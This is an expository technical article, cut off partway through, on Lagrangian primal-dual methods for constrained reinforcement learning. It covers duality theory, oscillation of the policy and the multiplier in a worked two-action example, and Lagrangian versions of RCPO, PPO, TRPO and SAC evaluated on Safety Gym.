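# Lagrangian primal-dual methods for constrained policy optimization

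## Constrained decision problems and the Lagrange multiplier

Lagrangian primal-dual methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping another quantity, such as a robot's collisions or a wireless network's energy use, below a set level. They multiply this quantity by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. During training, they raise the weight when the quantity is above its level and lower it when the quantity is below. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which mathematicians have used since the eighteenth century to optimise under constraints. The methods are called "primal-dual" because they update both the program's behaviour (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

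### Policies, returns and gradients

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The discounted return r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … gives later rewards less weight, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37. J_R(π) denotes the policy's expected discounted return over random start states, actions and transitions.

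To improve a policy, an algorithm needs an estimate of which actions do better than usual. The state value V_R(s) is the expected return from s onward under the current policy, and Q_R(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. The difference A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s) is the advantage of the action. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate these values from experience. A second network with parameters θ represents the policy, and training moves θ along the policy gradient:

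∇J_R(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

The expectation is over states, weighted by their discounted visits, and over actions drawn from the policy. The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Weighting it by the advantage makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

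A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) at each step and a cost limit d. Costs accumulate in the same way as rewards, into an expected discounted sum J_C(π), and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A task may have several costs, each with its own limit and multiplier, but one cost is enough to explain the method. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in some episodes.

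This section borrows a small navigation task from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). An agent on a grid must cross from left to right over one of two bridges. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. The shortest path crosses a bridge marked unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to stay off that bridge with 99% probability. For illustration, ignore discounting and suppose that the unsafe route earns 6, the detour earns 4, and each unsafe crossing has a constraint cost of 1 (these round numbers are not from the paper). If p is the probability of taking the unsafe bridge, then J_R = 4 + 2p, J_C = p and d = 0.01.

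A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each crossing, but the penalty coefficient only sets how much reward offsets a unit of cost, and nobody knows the resulting cost until training ends. A 1% limit states the requirement directly, so anyone can check whether the trained policy meets it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, that nobody can quietly relax such a limit and call it tuning.

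### The Lagrangian, the dual function and the saddle point

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If a fixed policy π violates the constraint, L decreases without bound as λ increases. If π satisfies the constraint, the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0 is J_R(π), attained at λ = 0. Maximising over policies after minimising over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

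Lagrangian methods rely on the opposite order. For a fixed λ, the dual function is the best Lagrangian value that any policy can reach:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

Computing D(λ) is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, since λd is a constant. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the best constrained reward, because the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the optimal constrained policy π*, for which the term −λ(J_C(π*) − d) is never negative. D is always convex in λ because it is the maximum of a collection of straight lines, one for each policy. The dual problem is to find λ*, the multiplier that gives the lowest and therefore tightest bound. The duality gap is the difference between D(λ*) and the best constrained reward. When the gap is zero and both optima exist, (π*, λ*) is a saddle point of L, meaning that no other policy raises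 L at λ* and no other multiplier lowers L at π*.

In the bridge task, L = 4 + 2p − λ(p − 0.01), where p is the fraction of episodes that use the unsafe bridge. For λ below 2, L is largest at p = 1, so D(λ) = 6 − 0.99λ. For λ above 2, L is largest at p = 0, so D(λ) = 4 + 0.01λ. The two lines meet at λ* = 2, where D reaches its minimum of 4.02. The best policy within the limit uses the unsafe bridge in 1% of episodes and earns 4 + 2 × 0.01 = 4.02, so the duality gap is zero.

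A zero gap has a consequence known as complementary slackness. The best constrained reward J_R(π*) equals D(λ*), which is at least L(π*, λ*), which in turn is at least J_R(π*). All of these must then be equal, and so

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Either the optimal policy's cost equals the limit or the multiplier λ* is zero. If the short route were also the safe one, the limit would not bind and λ* would be 0.

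The multiplier is also a price. Let v(d) be the best reward available under limit d. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a relation which, in the notation used here, reads

v(d + δ) ≤ v(d) + λ*δ

Loosening the limit by δ gains at most λ*δ of reward, and tightening it by δ loses at least that much. Where v is differentiable, λ* is its slope, which is the reward lost per unit reduction in cost at the margin. With λ* = 2, moving the limit from 1% to 2% allows one more short crossing per hundred episodes, which adds 0.02 to the expected reward.

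For this price to be finite, the limit must leave some room. Slater's condition asks for a policy π̄ that satisfies the limit strictly, J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0. Inserting π̄ into the dual function gives D(λ*) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ, and with a zero gap this rearranges to

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

For the bridges, always taking the detour gives ξ = 0.01, so the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which happens to be exact. Ding and colleagues call the condition mild because a designer usually knows some policy that is safely inside the limit. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Paternain and colleagues calls it strong because designers can set whatever limits they like. Each is right in some cases. A policy that stands still may have no collisions, but combining several limits, or setting one close to the lowest achievable cost, can make ξ tiny or leave no policy strictly inside the limits.

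### The basic loop

Primal-dual methods look for the saddle point by moving the policy up and the multiplier down on the same Lagrangian. One round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Update a reward critic and a cost critic, and estimate J_C.
3. Improve the policy: θ ← θ + η_p ∇(J_R − λJ_C).
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

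Step 3 is a normal policy gradient step with the combined advantage A_R − λA_C in place of A_R. Step 4 has a plus sign because the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and the update moves λ against that slope. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for incurring cost. Setting η_λ to zero turns the loop into a fixed-penalty method, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

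A strict limit makes the multiplier rise quickly and fall slowly. In the bridge task, if λ starts at 0, η_λ = 0.1, and the agent always takes the short route, each update adds 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so λ passes 2 after 21 updates. If the agent then switches entirely to the detour, each update subtracts only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

If a policy π_λ maximises the Lagrangian at λ, then d − J_C(π_λ) is a subgradient of the dual function D there, that is, the slope of a line that touches D at λ and lies nowhere above it. Step 4 is then subgradient descent on a convex function of one variable, so it can be expected to move λ toward λ*. This argument assumes that step 3 has found the maximiser, which would take a complete training run for every change of λ. Paternain and colleagues analyse that version and allow the maximisation to fall short by a bounded error. The usual loop takes only one or a few policy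 steps for each change of λ, and its guarantees need separate proofs, which a later section covers.

### Why there is no duality gap

The dual problem gives the right reward value only if the bound D(λ*) is tight, which is not guaranteed for non-convex problems. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example where it isn't: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But cos x + λ sin x is concave in x, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, and no λ gives the solution. For ε = 0.5, the true minimum is 0.87 and the best dual bound is 0.5. Policy optimisation seems vulnerable to the same problem, since Ding and colleagues construct a CMDP in which the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

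In policy optimization, by contrast, the policy can randomise and the limit applies to an average. If the cosine problem also allowed a coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2, the average sine would be 0.5, which meets the constraint. The average cosine would also be 0.5, which equals the dual bound, so there would be no duality gap.

For a CMDP, visit frequencies make this precise. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Then J_R is the sum of μ(s, a)r(s, a) over all pairs and J_C is the sum of μ(s, a)c(s, a). Both are linear in μ, although neither is concave in the policy. A non-negative table μ belongs to some policy exactly when visits balance in every state:

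Σ_a′ μ(s′, a′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and recovers the policy with π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_a′ μ(s, a′). The reward, cost limit and balance equations are all linear in μ, so the problem is a linear programme. The formulation and its strong duality are standard results, for which Ding and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained Markov decision processes.

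Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is also zero for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof relies on v(d) being concave. Given an optimal policy for each of two limits, the midpoint of their visit tables also belongs to some policy, because the balance equations are linear. That policy earns the average of the two rewards at the average of the two costs, so v at the midpoint limit is at least the average of v at the two limits. The same holds for any other mixture. Geometrically, D(λ) is the height at d of the lowest line with slope λ that lies on or above the whole curve v. Because v is concave, such a line touches it at d. Slater's condition keeps this line from being vertical, and its slope is λ*.

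The theorem assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers the case where a designer knows only a range for these probabilities and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. The worst case can then differ between policies, so one set of balance equations no longer covers them all. The paper gives an example with a non-zero duality gap, which shrinks to zero when the two ends of the range coincide.

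### The gap that neural policies leave

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the visit tables of those it can represent need not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose that for every policy π some parameters θ give a π_θ whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in total, in every state. If P* is the best constrained reward over all policies and D_θ* is the optimal dual value over the network's policies, then with one cost

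P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_R + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ)

B_R is the largest reward per step, B the largest cost per step, and λ_ε the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by Bε/(1 − γ). In the bridge task, groups of neighbouring grid cells had to share one action rule, which made the policy coarser. The gap grew as the policy got coarser, and the coarsest policy could not learn the task.

They describe the gap introduced by parametrisation as almost zero, which is generous. The same NeurIPS review objects that γ is usually close to 1, so the quotient can be large. At γ = 0.99 it multiplies every error by 100. The tightened limit can also make the bound empty. With d = 0.01 and costs of up to 1, no policy satisfies that limit strictly unless ε is below 0.0001. They concede that commonly used networks mostly output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot approximate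 every policy. The theorem is better evidence that richer networks shrink the gap than that the gap is small for any particular network.

### Why an optimal policy may have to be random

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws mostly on Altman's book. A cost limit removes this guarantee. In the bridge task, one deterministic choice earns 6 but breaks the limit, and the other earns 4 and leaves the allowance unused. The optimum, 4.02, requires a random choice at the fork. By the theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, the policy needs to randomize between two actions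 in at most one state.

Even with the right multiplier, the loop may not find the right policy. At λ = 2, every value of p in the bridge task gives the same Lagrangian, 4.02. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general. The unconstrained problem at λ* always has a deterministic solution, and every optimal policy of the constrained problem solves it too. So when the constrained optimum has to be random, the unconstrained problem has several solutions at λ*, and most of them may not solve the constrained problem. In the bridge task, the gradient pushes p towards 1 when λ is slightly below 2 and towards 0 when λ is slightly above 2, but nothing draws p to 1% at λ = 2. As a result, the policy and the multiplier can circle the solution without settling on it.

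## Why policy and multiplier oscillate: a problem with two actions

A problem with one state and two actions can produce this circling and is small enough to solve by hand. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is d = 0.5. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and at large positive θ the policy almost always chooses A. Each action's reward equals its cost, so J_R = J_C = p, and the best policy within the limit has p = 0.5. Raising the limit slightly would raise the best achievable reward by the same amount, so λ* = 1.

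### The tie at the optimal multiplier

The Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ

The best choice is p = 1 when λ is below 1 and p = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy ties, as in the bridge task at λ = 2. The dual function D(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.5λ and 0.5λ, so its graph is a V with its corner at λ = 1. D has no gradient at that corner. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dual function may not have a gradient where the best policy is not unique.

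With λ fixed at 1, a policy that starts at p = 0.9 therefore stays there, far above the limit. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call the hope of solving a CMDP with a fixed multiplier the "scalarization fallacy". On simulated robots, they found that agents trained with the multiplier fixed at the average of its final values from earlier runs did worse than agents trained with their own method, which adjusts policy and multiplier together. This result is consistent with the tie, but it isn't a clean test because the average is only an estimate of λ*.

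### A loop that never closes in

Suppose that the steps are so small that training behaves like continuous motion, with time t counted in updates. Gradient ascent on the policy and the usual multiplier update then give

dθ/dt = η_p (1 − λ) p(1 − p)

dλ/dt = η_λ (p − 0.5)

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. From θ = 0 and λ = 0, the motion has four phases:

1. λ is below 1, so p rises above 0.5, and λ starts to grow because cost is over the limit.
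2. λ passes 1 and p starts to fall. Cost is still over the limit, so λ continues to grow.
3. p drops below 0.5 while λ is at its highest, about 2. λ now falls, but it is still above 1, so p continues to drop.
4. λ falls below 1 and p climbs back to 0.5. By then λ is back at 0, and the cycle starts again.

The policy and the multiplier each depend on the other's past values. The multiplier peaks when the violation returns to zero, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks.

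Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the cycle repeats exactly. Since (p − 0.5)/(p(1 − p)) equals sinh θ, the result is

(1 − λ) dλ = (η_λ/η_p) sinh θ dθ

and integrating both sides shows that the quantity

(λ − 1)²/2 + (η_λ/η_p) cosh θ

keeps its starting value for ever. It is smallest at the solution, θ = 0 and λ = 1, and its contours are closed curves around that point. Training that starts on one of these curves stays on it, so it never gets closer to the solution and never moves further away.

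### How far cost overshoots

The conserved quantity gives the overshoot without any simulation. At θ = 0 and λ = 0 it equals 1/2 + η_λ/η_p. Cost peaks when λ = 1, where the first term vanishes, so

cosh θ_peak = 1 + η_p/(2η_λ)

With η_p = 1 and η_λ = 0.04, cosh θ_peak is 13.5, so θ_peak = 3.29 and p peaks at 0.96, nearly double the limit. Raising η_λ to 1 lowers cosh θ_peak to 1.5 and the peak in p to 0.72.

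Near the solution, p − 0.5 is about θ/4 and p(1 − p) is about 1/4. The equations then reduce to those of a frictionless spring with a period of 8π/√(η_p η_λ), or about 126 updates at η_p = 1 and η_λ = 0.04. The loop that starts at λ = 0 is too large for this approximation, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so the policy moves slowly there. Integrating the exact equations gives about 244 updates for that loop. The table covers four multiplier step sizes, all with η_p = 1.

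| η_λ | Peak cost | Updates to the peak | Updates per loop from λ = 0 | Updates per small loop near the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 214 | 856 | 251 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 61 | 244 | 126 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 15 | 61 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 7 | 27 | 25 |

A slower multiplier makes the cost overshoot higher and longer. During the first half of the loop, λ climbs from 0 to 2, and each update adds η_λ times the violation, so the violations in that half sum to 2/η_λ. That is 50 units of excess cost at η_λ = 0.04 and 2 units at η_λ = 1. Many convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that moves much more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that such a multiplier can let many policies break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Rescaling the reward also changes the overshoot,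 as measured in the section on sensitivity.

### What discrete updates change

Real training takes finite steps, and the order of the two updates matters. In the simultaneous version, the policy step uses the old λ and the multiplier step uses the cost of the old policy. The basic loop in the previous section is simultaneous because both steps use the same batch of experience. In the alternating version, the variable updated second uses the new value of the other.

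*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains geometrically why simultaneous updates move away from the solution. The continuous motion follows a circle, but a simultaneous step follows the tangent, so it always ends slightly outside the circle, and these errors accumulate. In the two-action problem, each simultaneous update near the solution multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η_p η_λ/16). This factor is only 1.00125 at η_λ = 0.04, but over a full turn of 126 updates the distance grows by 17%. At η_λ = 1, the distance more than doubles with every turn.

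The oscillations stop growing once they are large enough to reach λ = 0, because λ cannot go below zero. λ then stays at zero until p climbs back to 0.5, so the next cycle starts from almost the same point as a run with θ = 0 and λ = 0. Even a run that begins very close to the solution therefore ends up repeating the overshoot in the table.

Bailey and colleagues prove that alternating steps exactly conserve a slightly altered version of the energy in games where the payoff is a product of the two variables. The strategies then cycle without growth if √(η_1 η_2) is at most 2 divided by the strength of the coupling. The coupling here is 1/4 near the solution, so the condition is η_p η_λ ≤ 64, which ordinary step sizes easily satisfy. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the same kind of bound and contrasts alternating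 updates with simultaneous ones, which diverge in these games at any fixed step size.

When the updates start from θ = 0 and λ = 0 with η_p = η_λ = 1, cost peaks at 0.76 with simultaneous steps and 0.73 when the multiplier is updated first, compared with 0.72 in continuous time. All three reach the peak after about seven updates. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm already alternates, because it updates the multiplier first and then trains the policy with the new value, but alternating only keeps the oscillations from growing and doesn't remove them.

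### The average still reaches the limit

As long as λ stays above zero, it is a running total of violations, so after T updates

average of (p − 0.5) = (λ_T − λ_0)/(η_λ T)

Since λ stays between 0 and about 2, the average cost approaches 0.5 at a rate of 1/T even though p never settles. With η_λ = 0.04, the average exceeds the limit by at most about 0.05 after 1,000 updates and 0.005 after 10,000. If the floor at zero stops λ from going negative, λ ends up higher than the running total, so the average cost ends slightly below the limit.

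The argument depends on λ staying bounded. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) studies the game with payoff θ·φ and no limits on either variable. With alternating steps the average converges at the same 1/T rate, but with simultaneous steps it diverges along with the variables. Moskovitz and colleagues say that plain gradient steps still converge on average in this game, which cannot be right for simultaneous steps of fixed size. In a CMDP, probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and λ has a floor, which keeps the average from diverging.

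With a single state, averaging p is straightforward. With many states, *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) warns against averaging the action probabilities state by state, because visit frequencies are not linear in those probabilities. Drawing one whole policy at random from those produced in training averages the visit frequencies. A later section covers the theorems for that average policy.

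### An oscillator without friction

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, had analysed this kind of motion for general constrained problems in 1988. They minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0 by letting x descend the Lagrangian while λ grows at the rate g(x). Writing a dot for a rate of change and including the multiplier step size η_λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, the equations are

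ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = η_λ g(x)

Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives one second-order equation:

ẍ + Aẋ + η_λ g(x)∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and the matrix A acts as friction. The total energy, ½|ẋ|² + ½η_λ g², changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, that is, if f + λg curves upwards in every direction, the energy falls to zero and x settles at a constrained minimum. Platt and Barr show that this always happens in the quadratic programmes they consider, where the constraints are linear and f itself curves upwards.

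The friction comes only from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. A CMDP is a linear programme in visit frequencies, as the previous section showed, so A is zero when f = −J_R and g = J_C − d. While no visit frequency hits zero, the violation then obeys g̈ = −η_λ|∇g|² g, which is the equation of a spring without friction.

Writing the policy in terms of θ makes the problem curved but does not help. In the two-action problem with η_p = 1, the damping is

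A = (λ − 1) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

A is positive in the first phase of the cycle, when λ is below 1 and p is above 0.5, and again in the third. It is negative in the second and fourth. The motion regains in one phase the energy it lost in the previous one, so the loop closes. A is the curvature of L with its sign reversed. At λ = 1 the two actions tie, so L has the same value for every p and no curvature, which makes A exactly zero at the solution. The same holds in larger CMDPs whose best policy has to be random, because L at λ* is flat along the line of visit frequencies that joins the tied policies.

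Platt and Barr also met this problem when recovering a permutation matrix, a grid with a single "on" entry in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and their basic method oscillated without damping. It settled when they added a quadratic penalty on constraint violation, the idea behind augmented Lagrangians. PID updates instead add damping to the multiplier rule. Later sections cover both approaches.

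### The multiplier's best response

The equations so far assume small gradient steps. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the other extreme, where the policy is held fixed and the multiplier moves straight to its best value. For a policy with cost c, that value minimises λ(d − c) for λ between 0 and a cap λ_max. It is 0 if c < d, λ_max if c > d, and any value in the range if c = d. Control engineers call this switching between two extremes "bang-bang", and Yu and colleagues stress that it occurs even when the estimate of c is exact.

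The policy's response is also bang-bang, since the best p is 1 for λ below 1 and 0 for λ above 1. Suppose λ_max = 2 and the policy and multiplier take turns jumping to their best responses. Then λ = 0 leads to p = 1, which leads to λ = 2, then p = 0, and back to λ = 0. This four-step cycle never reaches the solution. Gradient steps move p and λ in the same directions, but gradually.

Yu and colleagues distinguish this switching from the oscillation of ordinary training, which they attribute to the coupling between multiplier and policy. The two-action problem supports the distinction because its λ changes smoothly but never settles. Regularisation also affects switching and oscillation differently. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the dual function smooth when the policy is re-optimised for every λ, but the frozen-policy problem stays linear in λ. A quadratic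 term in λ makes the response to a frozen policy continuous, although with that term alone the penalty stays at zero until cost exceeds the limit. The section on the final policy explains how such terms make the oscillation die out.

### The same pattern in published experiments

Lu and colleagues open their paper with an almost identical problem. The first arm gives a reward of 1, the second gives a constraint reward of 1, and the policy must collect an average constraint reward of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a cost limit of 0.3 in the two-action problem. They ran the natural policy gradient primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues for 1,000 updates, with a policy step of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and a multiplier step of 2/√1000 ≈ 0.063. The reward gap and constraint violation kept oscillating, while a method that regularises both the policy and the multiplier brought them to zero. Rewards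 were deterministic, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

The policy and multiplier still cycle under the natural gradient, which only drops the factor p(1 − p) from the policy's equation. For a limit d, the continuous motion then conserves (λ − 1)²/2 + (η_λ/η_p)(ln(1 + e^θ) − dθ), which also has closed contours.

Moskovitz and colleagues built a version with two states, where reward and cost are again equal and the limit is 1/2. With exact tables, the final policy oscillated but the average converged. With a neural network, the final policy still oscillated and averaging also failed, because they could only average the network's parameters, which does not average the policies' behaviour.

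Moskovitz and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its height. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over random seeds, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. Averaging can hide the oscillation because different runs are at different points of the cycle. The choice of limit can also hide it. When a limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable cost, either reward or cost dominates and the conflict mostly disappears. They found that the standard limits in one popular benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, were extreme enough to avoid oscillation, so a method that looks stable there may not be stable elsewhere.

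Stooke and colleagues saw the multiplier lag the cost by a quarter of a cycle in deep reinforcement learning. They trained a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200 on a task from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. In a second task with the same robot, they varied the multiplier's step size over a wide range. Larger steps made the oscillations smaller and faster, as in the table above. At the largest steps the oscillations disappeared, whereas the loops in the two-action problem shrink as η_λ grows but never vanish. Reward also fell at these settings, which Stooke and colleagues attribute to the multiplier changing so much between updates that the policy had little chance to learn the task.

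## Lagrangian PPO, TRPO and SAC on the Safety Gym benchmark

In the two-action problem, the gradients and the cost are known exactly. For a robot with a neural-network policy, a deep learning version of the basic loop has to estimate both from a limited batch of experience and keep each policy update small enough for those estimates to remain valid. Researchers mostly solved this by adding a multiplier to algorithms that already worked without constraints.

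### RCPO: one critic for reward and penalty

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, changed very little. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains the agent directly on the reward that the Lagrangian implies:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

The rest is an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. One critic learns the discounted value of r̂, which equals V_R − λV_C, and the policy update uses the advantage computed from that critic.

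RCPO updates the multiplier λ from the real constraint, measured on sampled episodes, rather than from the critic. A critic learns by comparing its value for a state with the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state. This works for discounted sums but not for a quantity such as the average torque over an episode, so RCPO uses the discounted penalty only to guide the policy.

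Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges if the critic learns fastest and the multiplier λ slowest, so that the policy has nearly settled before λ changes much. The theorem guarantees a policy that meets the limit, but not the best such policy. It also assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty meets the limit. Their example is a robot with a torque limit, where applying no torque is always acceptable.

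The RCPO experiments used six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25% and one million training steps per robot. The comparison runs used fixed penalty coefficients. Each cell in the table below gives final torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
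| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With the fixed coefficient of 0.1, Ant kept most of its reward, HalfCheetah's reward fell to about zero and Swimmer stayed above the limit. RCPO finished within two percentage points of the limit on five robots, although three of those ended slightly above it. Tessler and colleagues count these as near feasible.

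The Walker2d result is harder to explain. The agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO. A limit that does not bind should not reduce reward, because λ* is zero. The most likely explanation is that torque exceeded 25% earlier in training and pushed λ up, and that λ then fell very slowly because torque was only slightly below the limit.

### One training iteration with two critics

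RCPO trains a single critic on a target that contains the multiplier λ, so the critic's values go out of date whenever λ changes. With separate critics for reward and cost, a change in λ only changes how the algorithm weighs the two estimates, which remain valid.

The policy update usually comes from one of two standard algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) searches for the best policy within a small KL divergence of the current one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping its objective, so that moving an action's probability more than about 20% from its value when the data was collected does not improve the objective further.

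OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* and SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* document the constrained versions in two open-source libraries. One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows:

1. Collect a batch with the current policy, say 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. Add up the cost of each episode and take the average as the estimate of J_C.
3. Update λ with this estimate, as in the basic loop.
4. Use the two critics to estimate the advantages A_R and A_C of every recorded action.
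5. Combine them into one signal, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
6. Improve the policy with several passes over the batch, and stop early if it has moved too far.
7. Refit both critics to the new data.

Step 2 uses the undiscounted sum of costs because the limit applies to that sum. The critics discount, usually with γ = 0.99, so a collision 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. As in RCPO, the policy update therefore uses a discounted penalty, while the λ update uses the actual constraint. The policy update needs A_C because the average cost over episodes doesn't identify which actions caused the cost.

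The numerator in step 5 is the advantage for the Lagrangian. Dividing it by 1 + λ changes the size of the signal but not which policy is best for a given λ, since 1 + λ is a positive constant. If λ = 9 and the reward and cost advantages are of similar size, the undivided signal can be ten times as large as the reward advantage alone. After division, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. The weights add up to one, so a policy step size that worked without constraints should still be reasonable. However, a large λ leaves little weight on reward.

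For TRPO the division makes almost no difference. With g as the gradient, H as the curvature of the KL divergence and δ as the permitted distance, the TRPO step is

√(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

and multiplying g by a constant leaves this unchanged.

SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. It uses Adam to make the updates smooth, but this means that at the start of training λ rises hardly faster after a severe violation than after a mild one. If the average cost is 50 and the limit is 25, a plain update with SafePO's step size of 0.035 would add 0.875 to λ. Adam's first step adds only 0.035, and it would add the same amount if the cost were 500.

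The libraries also implement algorithms of the same name differently. The development version of OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* clips only the reward part of the PPO objective, whereas SafePO combines the reward and cost advantages first, so the clipping applies to both. OmniSafe's explanation puts the multiplier update after the policy update, but its function list puts it before.

### SAC-Lagrangian and stored data

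PPO and TRPO discard each batch after one iteration. Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its experience in a buffer, trains on random samples from it, and adds an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random. In SAC-Lagrangian the critics estimate Q_R and Q_C, and the policy maximises

Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a) + α · entropy

where α sets the size of the bonus. Reusing data is attractive when mistakes are costly, because the agent can learn from one collision many times.

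The stored data complicates the multiplier update, though, because it reflects the costs of old policies, so the average cost in the buffer is not J_C for the current policy. The algorithm has to estimate J_C from recent episodes or with the cost critic. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, credit SAC-Lagrangian with better sample efficiency than early methods, but note that its value estimates are biased and that it has no formal safety guarantee. An underestimate in Q_C is particularly harmful because the policy moves towards actions the critic wrongly rates as low-cost.

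### The 2019 experiment

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and used it to compare Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 extension of TRPO. At each update, CPO looks for the best nearby policy whose estimated cost stays within the limit, and it calculates the penalty coefficient from scratch. In theory, this bounds how far the policy can exceed the limit after any update.

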